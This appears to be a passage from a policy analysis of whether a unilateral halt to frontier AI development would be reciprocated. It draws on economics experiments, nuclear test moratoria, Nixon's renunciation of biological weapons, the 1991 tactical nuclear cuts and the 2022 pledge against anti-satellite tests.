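Yu and Kocher (2020) list several studies in which leading by example raised contributions and several in which the effect was weak or not statistically significant. In a two-player experiment by Gächter and others, second players punished first players who contributed nothing but were unwilling to reward those who contributed. If governments behaved like that, a country would get little reward for stopping but might provoke others by racing.

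The extra effect of exclusion suggests that a halt might work better if the country that stopped could also deny something to countries that didn't. For example, the United States could make access to advanced chips depend on restraint. This would no longer test only the effect of setting an example, since rivals might respond to the threat rather than the halt. China can also build its own chip industry, whereas a member excluded from a laboratory group can't set up its own fund.

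### From players to governments

In the online experiment by Gächter and colleagues, participants earned $4.59 on average, and someone who cooperated and was exploited lost at most a few dollars. A government that stopped AI development might fear losing a war, so it would probably demand more assurance before going first. But larger stakes also make a race between governments more frightening, which could make them more willing to go first. The experiments can't show which fear would be stronger.

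Players in these experiments also see exactly what the other side has done, whereas a rival could misread an AI halt. Suppose that in the first game in the table, there is a 30 percent chance that the second player mistakes cooperation for defection and responds accordingly. The first player's average payoff from cooperating then falls from 295 to about 254, less than the 268 from defecting. Outside inspection could make such mistakes less likely, so it would be useful even for a halt that no treaty required.

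The use of student participants is less clearly a problem. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more rational than undergraduates, they should follow the costly signaling model more closely and cooperate more often than the students did. But they also note an earlier experiment in which military officers and students made significantly different choices. The officers were more reluctant to do nothing and gathered less information. A president may also understand a rival's concession but be unable to reciprocate because of opposition from generals, companies or voters.

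*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, 2014) examined whether citizens of the United States and 25 other countries wanted their governments to cut fossil-fuel use only if other countries did the same. It found little enthusiasm for this kind of reciprocity. Support was considerably higher for imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries and for shaming them publicly, especially if they were violating a treaty.

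This is evidence against the hope that one country's restraint would by itself create public pressure elsewhere, and against the fear that voters would abandon restraint as soon as a rival refused to follow. The greater support for punishing treaty violators is a reason to start with an agreement, because a country that ignores another's voluntary halt has broken no promise. But climate change is gradual, and voters might be less tolerant of a rival that was gaining a military advantage.

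There seems to be no published experiment or expert wargame in which one side pauses AI and the other decides how to respond. Researchers could give officials a briefing about a rival's halt and randomly vary the terms of the halt. Some officials would read that it was unconditional, some that it would expire in a year unless their country responded, and some that it would begin only if their country agreed. Researchers could also vary whether inspectors had confirmed the halt and whether the rival had published the alarming results that prompted it. Officials' answers, though hypothetical, would be closer to the decision Beijing would face than students' choices in experiments with a few dollars at stake.

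## Nuclear test halts declared by one side, 1958 to 1996

Several times between 1958 and 1992, a nuclear power stopped testing bombs before any treaty required it to, and its rivals had to decide whether to stop too. Designers rely on tests to find out whether a new weapon works, so a halt slows the improvement of nuclear weapons but leaves existing ones in place. A halt to large AI training runs would similarly leave existing models in use.

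| Who stopped first | Condition | Who followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Free to resume if the others kept testing | United States and Britain, seven months later | Joint halt until September 1961, no treaty |
| United States, June 1963, in the atmosphere only | Would not be the first to resume | Soviet Union, which had not tested that year | Limited Test Ban Treaty, eight weeks later |
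| Soviet Union, August 1985 | Until a deadline, which it kept extending | Nobody | Soviet tests resumed in early 1987, no treaty |
| Soviet Union, October 1991 | For one year, later extended | France after six months, the United States after a year | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, September 1996 |

### The three-power halt of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop all its nuclear tests. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to the American and British governments that Moscow would consider itself free to resume testing if they refused to stop too, according to *End of Nuclear Tests*, a news report in Papers Past.

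Moscow gave up little at first by halting its tests in 1958, because Soviet scientists had just finished a series and had results to analyse, while the Americans were about to begin their own. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, concludes that Moscow timed the announcement to its own short-term advantage. President Eisenhower thought so too. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), he complained that the Soviets had put their promise in headlines and the exception to it in small type. According to *Press Views On A-Test Ban* (Papers Past), American newspapers worried less about Soviet sincerity than about the "devastating propaganda lead" that their own government had allowed.

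The United States went ahead with its tests that spring and summer. Eisenhower enlarged the series because he was considering a halt afterwards and wanted the laboratories to collect as much data as they could. But his advisers were changing their minds about a halt. On 30 April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to him that foreign opposition to Washington's insistence on its freedom to test shielded the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. The Pentagon replied that a halt would be a military disadvantage, while Eisenhower's science adviser said it would preserve an American lead. Eisenhower sided with the State Department in August, remarking that some opponents of a halt had ignored "the question of world political position".

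These records are good evidence that one state's halt affected a rival's decision, though it wasn't the only influence. Eisenhower had been interested in a halt since at least 1954, when he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Public fear of radioactive fallout was growing, and scientists from both sides had just spent the summer in Geneva working out how to detect violations. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that Eisenhower announced his decision the day after they finished. He offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when negotiations on a permanent ban would open, provided the Soviet Union did the same.

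Announcing the starting date in advance gave all three nuclear powers a reason to hurry their tests. The Soviet Union, which had stopped for about six months while the United States went on testing, resumed in September 1958. *Time* reported that the Soviets meant to continue until they had roughly matched the American and British total for the year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), the three countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before. A government that announced an AI halt for a future date might set off a similar rush of training runs.

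Two of the Soviet tests took place on 1 and 3 November, after the agreed date. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would not resume testing for the time being and hoped the Soviets would stop too. The Soviets did stop, and none of the three countries tested in 1959 or 1960. The halt therefore began with two one-sided acts. The second, the American decision not to resume testing after the Soviets had broken the terms, probably mattered more.

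### How it ended

The negotiations failed over inspection. The scientists in Geneva had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In January 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that new American data put the limit nearer 20 kilotons. Burr and Montford say that this more pessimistic estimate turned out to be wrong, but Washington responded by demanding more inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev disliked the whole idea of inspections, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

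The promises not to test weakened in 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. American laboratories continued weapons research, and he had approved a few experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks at least violated the spirit of the halt. According to McDonnell, the Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to test as long as the United States and Britain refrained. *Time* described the promise as lasting until "somebody else" tested.

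France, an American ally that had taken no part in the halt, tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960 and four more by the end of 1961. Its tests gave the Soviet Union a possible excuse to resume testing, but the Soviet Union waited more than eighteen months after the first of them, so they can't have been enough by themselves to make it resume.

By June 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, and President Kennedy was telling congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. His defence secretary recommended preparing to test in July. Khrushchev acted first, announcing on 30 August that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and the first explosion came two days later.

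The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961. It could hardly have done so without preparing during the halt. The United States resumed testing on 15 September with a hastily assembled series that produced little useful data. It carried out only ten tests that year, but 96 in 1962. The halt therefore hurt the United States mainly by leaving it less ready to test for some months. It also preserved an American lead, since by the end of 1958 the United States had tested 194 times and the Soviet Union 83 times. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed the halt.

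### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and would not be the first to resume. On 5 August, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

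The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". He thought one side's largely symbolic gestures had lowered tension until the two sides could negotiate. The Belfer Center essay that presents Kennedy's overture as a case of GRIT agrees, and says that the Soviet Union reciprocated the halt and that this led directly to the treaty. The two governments also agreed on a hotline less than ten days after the speech. According to Russia Matters, each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons in the following months. They had not negotiated these steps in detail. Etzioni thought the process had stalled by autumn, but the Belfer Center essay says he overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

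The timing fits Etzioni's account, but the Soviet Union had already stopped testing when Kennedy made his pledge, and it carried out no tests of any kind in 1963. Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had just completed its largest test series ever and continued to test underground, for a total of 47 tests in 1963.

Another explanation for the treaty is that diplomacy was already well advanced. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they had been exchanging secret messages for months. The United States had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and limited bans again in 1961 and 1962. When Kennedy declared the halt, he announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records, so the speech can't have brought those talks about.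 Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was determined to test nuclear weapons. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted a treaty in order to isolate China.

This explanation can also be overstated, because arranging a meeting doesn't settle its result. The two sides were still stuck over inspections for a complete ban. Washington had come down from 20 a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but Moscow offered two or three. A briefing paper in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) says a complete ban was impossible because of this dispute, which was over whether instruments outside the country could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev had refused to consider a limited ban until late that spring. Kennedy's adviser Carl Kaysen told WGBH that the American team still expected to discuss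 a complete one when it left for Moscow. So Khrushchev changed his mind within a few weeks, and the speech, which he called the best by any president since Roosevelt, may have been part of the reason.

The speech grew out of private messages that the journalist Norman Cousins carried between the two leaders. In April 1963 he reported that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's tepid response, and Kennedy asked what would reassure him. According to American University, Cousins proposed the speech and submitted a draft, which Kennedy's advisers developed without consulting the State Department, the CIA or the military chiefs. These origins may explain why Moscow took the speech as sincere, whereas Washington had seen the 1958 announcement as a stunt. But they also make the case a poor test of stopping first, because each leader had already learned a good deal through private contact about what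 the other wanted.

The treaty stopped less testing than the unsigned halt had. Kennedy's military chiefs accepted it on condition that testing continued underground, and the United States averaged 46 tests a year from 1964 to 1968, up from 17 a year from 1953 to 1957. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did very little to restrain weapons development, but it helped public health by ending fallout from American and Soviet tests in the open air. The New York Review of Books cited it as the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion", which is unfair to that health benefit.

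### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, provided the clearest test of what happens when one side halts testing and its rival refuses to join. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* noted conflicting reports in April. The official news agency suggested that the Soviet Union would stop in August whatever America did, while a message to an American research centre made the halt depend on others. Gorbachev resolved the question in July by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until at least 1 January, and he invited the United States to join.

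President Reagan said a ban would be fine if the United States had completed its own tests and the Soviets were doing no more, according to The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). His administration believed it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and its deterrent credible for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's decision to resume testing in 1961 was still damaging Soviet credibility in December 1985, when a White House statement, held by the Reagan Library, said that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier halt with the most intensive test series ever.

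American officials also dismissed the halt as a rest after a completed series. That was a fair description of the March 1958 halt, but the test counts support it less well for 1985. The Soviet Union had carried out ten tests by early August 1985, a slower pace than in any of the previous five years. The counts don't show whether its designers had finished the work that mattered to them, but they didn't rush to test beforehand as they had in 1958. Judging by their average rate from 1980 to 1984, the Soviets gave up about 35 tests before they resumed in early 1987. The United States tested 14 times in 1986 alone. The Soviets carried out 23 tests in 1987, about their old average, so they didn't quickly make up the missed tests.

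Under the theory of costly signals, the Soviet Union's decision to give up 35 tests should have been evidence of its sincerity. Washington didn't take it that way because it could see that Moscow also gained publicity from the halt. In an August 1986 memo, *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs called the halt a centrepiece of Soviet propaganda. He thought Gorbachev had extended it because it was beginning to get results in Congress and among America's allies. The memo doesn't show that Gorbachev was bluffing, since a state can stop sincerely and enjoy the publicity too. But the publicity could also have made the halt worthwhile for a government that only wanted to embarrass its rival. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed his 1986 disarmament programme, which included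 a test ban, as propaganda.

Gorbachev's deadlines had little force. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the next American explosion. The United States tested later that month, and the Soviet Union continued its halt anyway, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. In August he extended the halt to the end of the year. Moscow did not announce until December that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The extensions kept the offer open, but they also allowed the United States to test for a year and a half without ending the Soviet halt.

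The halt had more effect on people outside the White House. In December 1985 Gorbachev hinted that American inspectors could visit if Washington joined the halt, something the Soviets had refused for decades. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three earthquake-recording stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Moscow risked little by letting Americans monitor a site where it had stopped testing, and a Soviet scientist explained that it had approved the project to convince sceptics that a ban could be verified.

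American scientists were operating equipment there by late summer. The permanent stations would use instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that these would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of TNT. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet scientists visit the matching sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device.

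On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year. The NRDC gives its own project some of the credit, but Matlock's memo of the same month is independent evidence that the halt was gaining support in Congress. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the provision just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. The Soviet halt had come fairly close to changing American policy against the president's wishes.

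An earth tremor that August also provided a small test of verification. It occurred near the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, in an area with few earthquakes, while Moscow claimed to be observing its halt. Records from stations in the region weren't enough to identify it, but Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that records from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated such uncertainties because they wanted to keep testing. Reagan's remark about completing American tests suggests that better instruments alone would not have persuaded him to stop.

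### From the halts of 1991 and 1992 to a treaty

The Soviet Union's last test took place on 24 October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another one-year halt, and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union broke up. This time other countries followed, beginning with France in April 1992. The United States tested for the last time that September. Congress then wrote a nine-month halt into a spending law, which President George H. W. Bush signed although he had wanted to keep testing. President Clinton extended the halt.

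It is unclear whether Gorbachev's method had finally worked, because he was no longer entirely free to keep testing. In August 1991 the president of Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets had placed a test device in the ground there in 1991, expecting to fire it, and it was still there. Their halt was therefore partly an effect of their country's collapse. That collapse also removed the main American reason for new weapons, so it could have led the United States to stop testing even if Moscow had announced nothing.

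Britain stopped testing because it had nowhere to test once the Americans stopped. It had carried out all its tests since 1962 at the American site in Nevada, according to a note to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The hope that Chinese AI companies would slow down if they had no new American models to copy is based on a similar dependence, but China does not depend on the United States as completely as Britain did.

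China continued to test, with two explosions in 1992 and seven more from 1993 to 1996. Negotiations on a complete ban still began in 1994. In 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended his country's halt, and France carried out six tests, the last on 27 January 1996. China's last test was on 29 July 1996, and all five countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September. France and China had followed the pattern of 1958 by finishing their tests before agreeing to stop.

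The United States and Russia kept to their testing halts in the 1990s while other countries continued, although they had abandoned an earlier halt in 1961. They probably did so partly because they had little to fear from the countries still testing. By 1992 the United States had conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China's total would reach only 45. A few more Chinese tests could not close that gap. A country that halted AI development would not have that security if its rival were only months behind.

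The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because eight states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and a ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, as of October 2025, the Arms Control Association's tally listed tests after 1996 only by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed the treaty.

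### What the halts show about cause

A halt seems to have influenced a rival mainly when the rival's leaders already saw something to gain from stopping together. Eisenhower had shown interest in a joint stop four years before the Soviet announcement, and Kennedy had inherited negotiations and wanted a treaty. Reagan did not want to stop until he had finished testing, and 18 months of Soviet restraint didn't change his mind. The assurance game would predict this pattern. Some of the evidence about each president's wishes dates from before he had to respond, so the explanation isn't merely circular.

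Britain's record supports the same conclusion. It observed a one-sided halt between 1965 and 1974. From 1966 through 1973, when Britain carried out no tests, the United States tested 306 times and the Soviet Union 151 times. However, neither superpower had much reason to care what Britain did.

There were few such halts, and governments tended to announce them when they had finished a test series, when money was short, or when they already expected a good response. Each apparent success also has other possible causes, such as fear of fallout in 1958, the Cuban missile crisis in 1963 and the end of the Cold War in 1992. Nobody can say whether the treaties would have come about anyway. The strongest causal evidence is in records of what officials said to each other, above all Dulles's 1958 memo, but even that memo shows a government responding more to world opinion than to a rival's goodwill.

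In none of the four episodes was the leading country the first to stop its whole programme. The Soviet Union announced three of the halts, and each time it had carried out fewer tests than the United States. The United States was ahead when Kennedy announced the other halt, but he gave up only tests in the atmosphere. Advocates of a lone AI halt usually want the leading country to stop all frontier development. That country would have to give up more, and the follower might see the halt as an opportunity.

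The record also poses a problem for people who want to begin with an agreement. From 1958 to 1963, diplomats tried and failed to negotiate a complete ban, mostly because they disagreed over a few inspections a year. For nearly three of those years, the three governments weren't testing. Their informal halt achieved more than the treaty they eventually signed, but it left each of them free to resume testing at two days' notice.

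### A test and a training run

All these halts depended on nuclear explosions being hard to hide. An explosion sends waves through the ground that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away, and in the open air it also scatters radioactive debris. When another tremor near the Russian Arctic site raised suspicion in August 1997, experts in four Western countries agreed that it was a small earthquake. They had recordings of earlier Russian explosions to compare it with, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1997). Outsiders could therefore usually tell whether a halt was holding. Doubts centred on small underground tests, but those doubts were enough to prevent a complete ban in 1963.

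A training run, unlike a nuclear test, produces no tremors or radioactive debris, and its data centre may look much the same from outside when it is only serving customers. The Chinese government would therefore have little evidence that an American halt was real unless Americans let Chinese inspectors in, as Moscow let American scientists into Kazakhstan. Those scientists had an easier task because an unused test site is quiet. Inspectors in a working data centre would have to distinguish a forbidden computation from the permitted ones running beside it.

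## Weapons given up without waiting for a treaty: germ weapons, short-range nuclear arms and anti-satellite tests

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, although no treaty prohibited such weapons and no rival had promised to stop too. In the nuclear test halts, by contrast, the leading country never stopped its whole programme first. The United States later made two moves similar to its 1969 decision, withdrawing most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and pledging in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests.

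The United States' rivals responded differently each time. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after the United States renounced such weapons in 1969, but in 1991 it announced nuclear cuts to match the American ones within eight days. Russia and China voted against the 2022 pledge to stop anti-satellite tests at the United Nations.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The American germ weapons programme began during the Second World War and was working by 1969. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the military used caged monkeys on boats as targets and found that aircraft could spread lethal germs over a very large area. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that President Nixon ended the programme just as it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort".

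The programme was also becoming a political burden. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test site in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises documents in which Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the United States didn't settle its position. The National Security Council was already reviewing the whole subject.

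Nixon's advisers gave him two main reasons to give up germ weapons. The first was that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs also take days to make people ill and depend on the weather, so a general could hardly plan a battle around them.

The second reason came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government. He argued that American research was showing countries without germ weapons how to kill on a huge scale at low cost. A rich country with nuclear weapons has an interest in keeping mass destruction expensive. If it perfected a cheap alternative, poorer countries could copy the result and threaten the rich country with mass destruction they otherwise couldn't afford.

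The military chiefs wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but Nixon overruled them. He announced the decision on 25 November 1969, after meeting congressional leaders (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The United States renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and in February 1970 it added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defences.

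Nixon didn't make any of this depend on what Moscow did. He was much more cautious about chemical weapons. In his statement, held in the Meselson Archive, he renounced only their first use, so the United States could keep its stocks and retaliate with them. In the same statement, he backed the principles of a British draft treaty against germ warfare but asked for clearer safeguards. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put the decision into effect, Kissinger told a committee of senior officials to review the remaining biological research every year.

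### The treaty and the secret programme

Britain's draft covered only germ weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons.

Nixon's decision probably made the convention much easier to conclude, because the United States no longer had a programme to protect. It also gave the United States less reason to bargain over inspections. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

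Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It applied new genetic engineering techniques to weapons, something the abandoned American programme had never done. The Soviet military also ran its own germ laboratories. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director.

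In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from the plant, but they learned the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

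### Did Moscow believe the Americans had stopped?

Many people in the Soviet programme apparently didn't believe that the United States had stopped, so the stop couldn't reassure them. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a deception and assumed they were racing a hidden American programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report evidence of an offensive programme.

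American spies may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work. This was presumably meant to make the Soviets waste money. If he is right, the FBI was undermining the government's own signal that it had given up germ weapons.

Alibek can tell us what Biopreparat's staff believed, but not what Soviet leaders believed in the early 1970s, because he joined the organisation in 1975 and took no part in the decision to create it. His colleagues also had a motive to believe in an American programme, since it would justify their own.

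Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, gave a different explanation. He recalled that the Soviet military was willing to sign the convention because, without inspections, nobody would know whether it complied. On this account, the generals wanted the weapons for their own sake. Soviet scientists had another motive, which was to use military money to catch up with the West in molecular biology.

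These explanations are compatible, since a general who planned to cheat would expect the Americans to do the same. But they have different implications for a government thinking of stopping first. If disbelief was the main cause, the United States might have changed Soviet behaviour by inviting Soviet scientists to its closed plants in 1972 instead of 1991. If the generals wanted the weapons anyway, the visit would only have confirmed that they were ahead. Shevchenko's account and the scale of the expansion favour the second view, though nobody tested it by arranging an earlier visit.

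The renunciation was easier to doubt because it permitted research on defences. A laboratory that develops a vaccine against anthrax has to grow anthrax, and an outsider can't easily tell why. A country that halted advanced AI development but continued safety research would invite similar suspicion.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

The 1991 exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best example of a state showing restraint and its rival doing the same. Both countries had thousands of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges, and no treaty limited them. After hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August of that year, US officials began to worry about who would control the Soviet weapons if the country fell apart.

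On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and naval air bases. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. In the same announcement, he declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added that it would destroy half of its air-defence warheads and half of its tactical weapons for aircraft.

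The Soviet side had much more to remove. Outside estimates of its tactical stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads. By May 1992 Russia had brought back all the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics, and by July the United States had completed its withdrawals. The two countries had taken nine years to negotiate their treaty on long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than twelve weeks after Gorbachev's reply. If Bush had insisted on negotiating first, the Soviet Union might have dissolved before the two sides reached an agreement.

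But Gorbachev hardly needed persuading, because he was as worried as Bush about losing control of these weapons. He had announced the withdrawal of 500 tactical warheads from Eastern Europe in 1989, and his forces were already moving others out of restless republics. Bush's announcement let him order deep cuts without appearing to disarm alone, which may have mattered when his generals had just supported a coup.

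The United States also gave up little of military value. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July. American shells and missiles in Germany could reach only Germany itself or countries the United States now hoped to befriend. The air force kept its nuclear bombs in Europe.

Moving so quickly had a drawback that became clear later, because the two governments never exchanged lists of their tactical weapons or agreed on inspections. Russia says it cut its stock by three quarters, but nobody outside the country can check the figure. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises about weapons for ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Later American reports repeated the complaint. In 2023 President Putin said that Russia was placing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had given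 up the last of its own in 1992.

Estimates now put Russia's stock at between one and two thousand tactical warheads and the United States' at about 200. The exchange therefore left Russia with a large advantage in these weapons, though Russia already had one in 1991. Even if Russia kept several hundred warheads it had promised to destroy, its stock is a small fraction of what it was then.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

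In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile. Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022) reports that the test left at least 1,500 trackable fragments, and that the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to take shelter several times. Audrey Schaffer, who worked on space policy at the White House, later said the test "really spurred us to action".

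On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth to hit their target. The pledge does not cover tests that miss on purpose, weapons already in orbit, lasers or jamming. It also does not restrict developing, owning or using the missiles.

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, at an altitude of only 241 kilometres, so the fragments fell back to Earth within 40 days. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, welcomed the pledge but said it formalised what had been "implicit U.S. policy since 2008", according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating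 Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests are of little military use to anyone. The Pentagon was among the pledge's earliest supporters.

Canada made the same promise within weeks, in May, and New Zealand did so in July. Japan and Germany joined in September, followed by Britain and South Korea in early October, according to SpaceNews' *UK, South Korea join ASAT test ban, raising like-minded countries to seven* (2022). *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023), a study for the Secure World Foundation, counted 37 states that had made the promise by October 2023, including the United States and the members of the European Union.

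The American pledge prompted some other states to make their own. Japan said it had decided after considering the American announcement, and an unnamed Western official told Sooi that the American pledge had led directly to one by the official's own country. But only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and Russia, China and India did not join. All 36 states that followed the United States were therefore giving up a kind of test they had never run.

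Their promises still have some value. Japan's navy has the same type of missile that the United States used in 2008, and a country will more readily promise not to test before it has built a programme around testing. South Korean officials considered how a new norm would affect their adversaries' capabilities as well as their own. Still, a diplomat from the Philippines, which has no such missiles, told Sooi that the states that do should be the ones to declare a halt.

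On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution asking every state to make the pledge:

| Vote | Number of states | Position of the four states that had run such tests |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 155 | United States |
| Against | 9 | Russia, China |
| Abstained | 9 | India |

Ten months later, fewer than a quarter of the states that voted in favour had made the pledge themselves. Brazil urged others to make it but had not done so itself. South Africa had voted in favour after American briefings on the danger of debris. One of its officials explained that voting for a short resolution was easy, but a national commitment required legal and technical experts that many developing countries lack.

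### Why Russia and China refused

Russia and China said they wanted a binding treaty first, and had proposed one in 2008 that would prohibit weapons in space. China told the United Nations that the American initiative avoided such a treaty and that its "motives and sincerity" were "dubious". The Russian and Chinese draft would have restricted what the United States could put into orbit, but France pointed out that it didn't cover threats from the ground, including missiles of the kind China had used in 2007 to create the largest cloud of debris then known.

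Each side proposed to limit what worried it most about the other. That would explain the refusals even if no one doubted that Washington would keep its word.

Russia also argued that the pledge would leave some states with a sword and others without a shield. Iran similarly complained that it discriminated against countries that had not yet tested. This complaint makes sense coming from Iran, but less so from Russia and China, which had already shown that their missiles worked. Their stronger objection is that the United States could keep improving its anti-satellite skills through missile-defence tests, because an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can often hit a satellite in low orbit too. A Russian expert asked whether anyone would distinguish between the two kinds of test.

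A Chinese expert interviewed by Sooi argued that a state that has already shown it can destroy a satellite has no technical reason to do it again, and that the debris would bring international anger and perhaps claims for damages. The state might still want to do so in a grave crisis, to show its determination before a war began. The expert believed that the pledge was meant to take this option away from America's rivals, while the United States could destroy another satellite and call it an emergency, as it had in 2008 when it said it was protecting people on the ground.

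If this is right, the United States gave up something it didn't expect to need and asked China to give up something China might need. The pledge would then have been almost worthless as evidence of good faith, because a government seeking only an advantage would have made it too. The expert's view isn't official policy, but it matches China's public description of the resolution as a way to seek advantage under the guise of arms control.

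The timing was also bad, because Russia had invaded Ukraine less than two months before Harris spoke. A Russian expert told Sooi that before the invasion there had been signs of a possible compromise, in which states would begin with informal norms and work towards a treaty. India's reasons for abstaining are less clear, because no state that abstained was available for an interview.

Since then the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't mention. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites. It discusses reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) notes that the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals.

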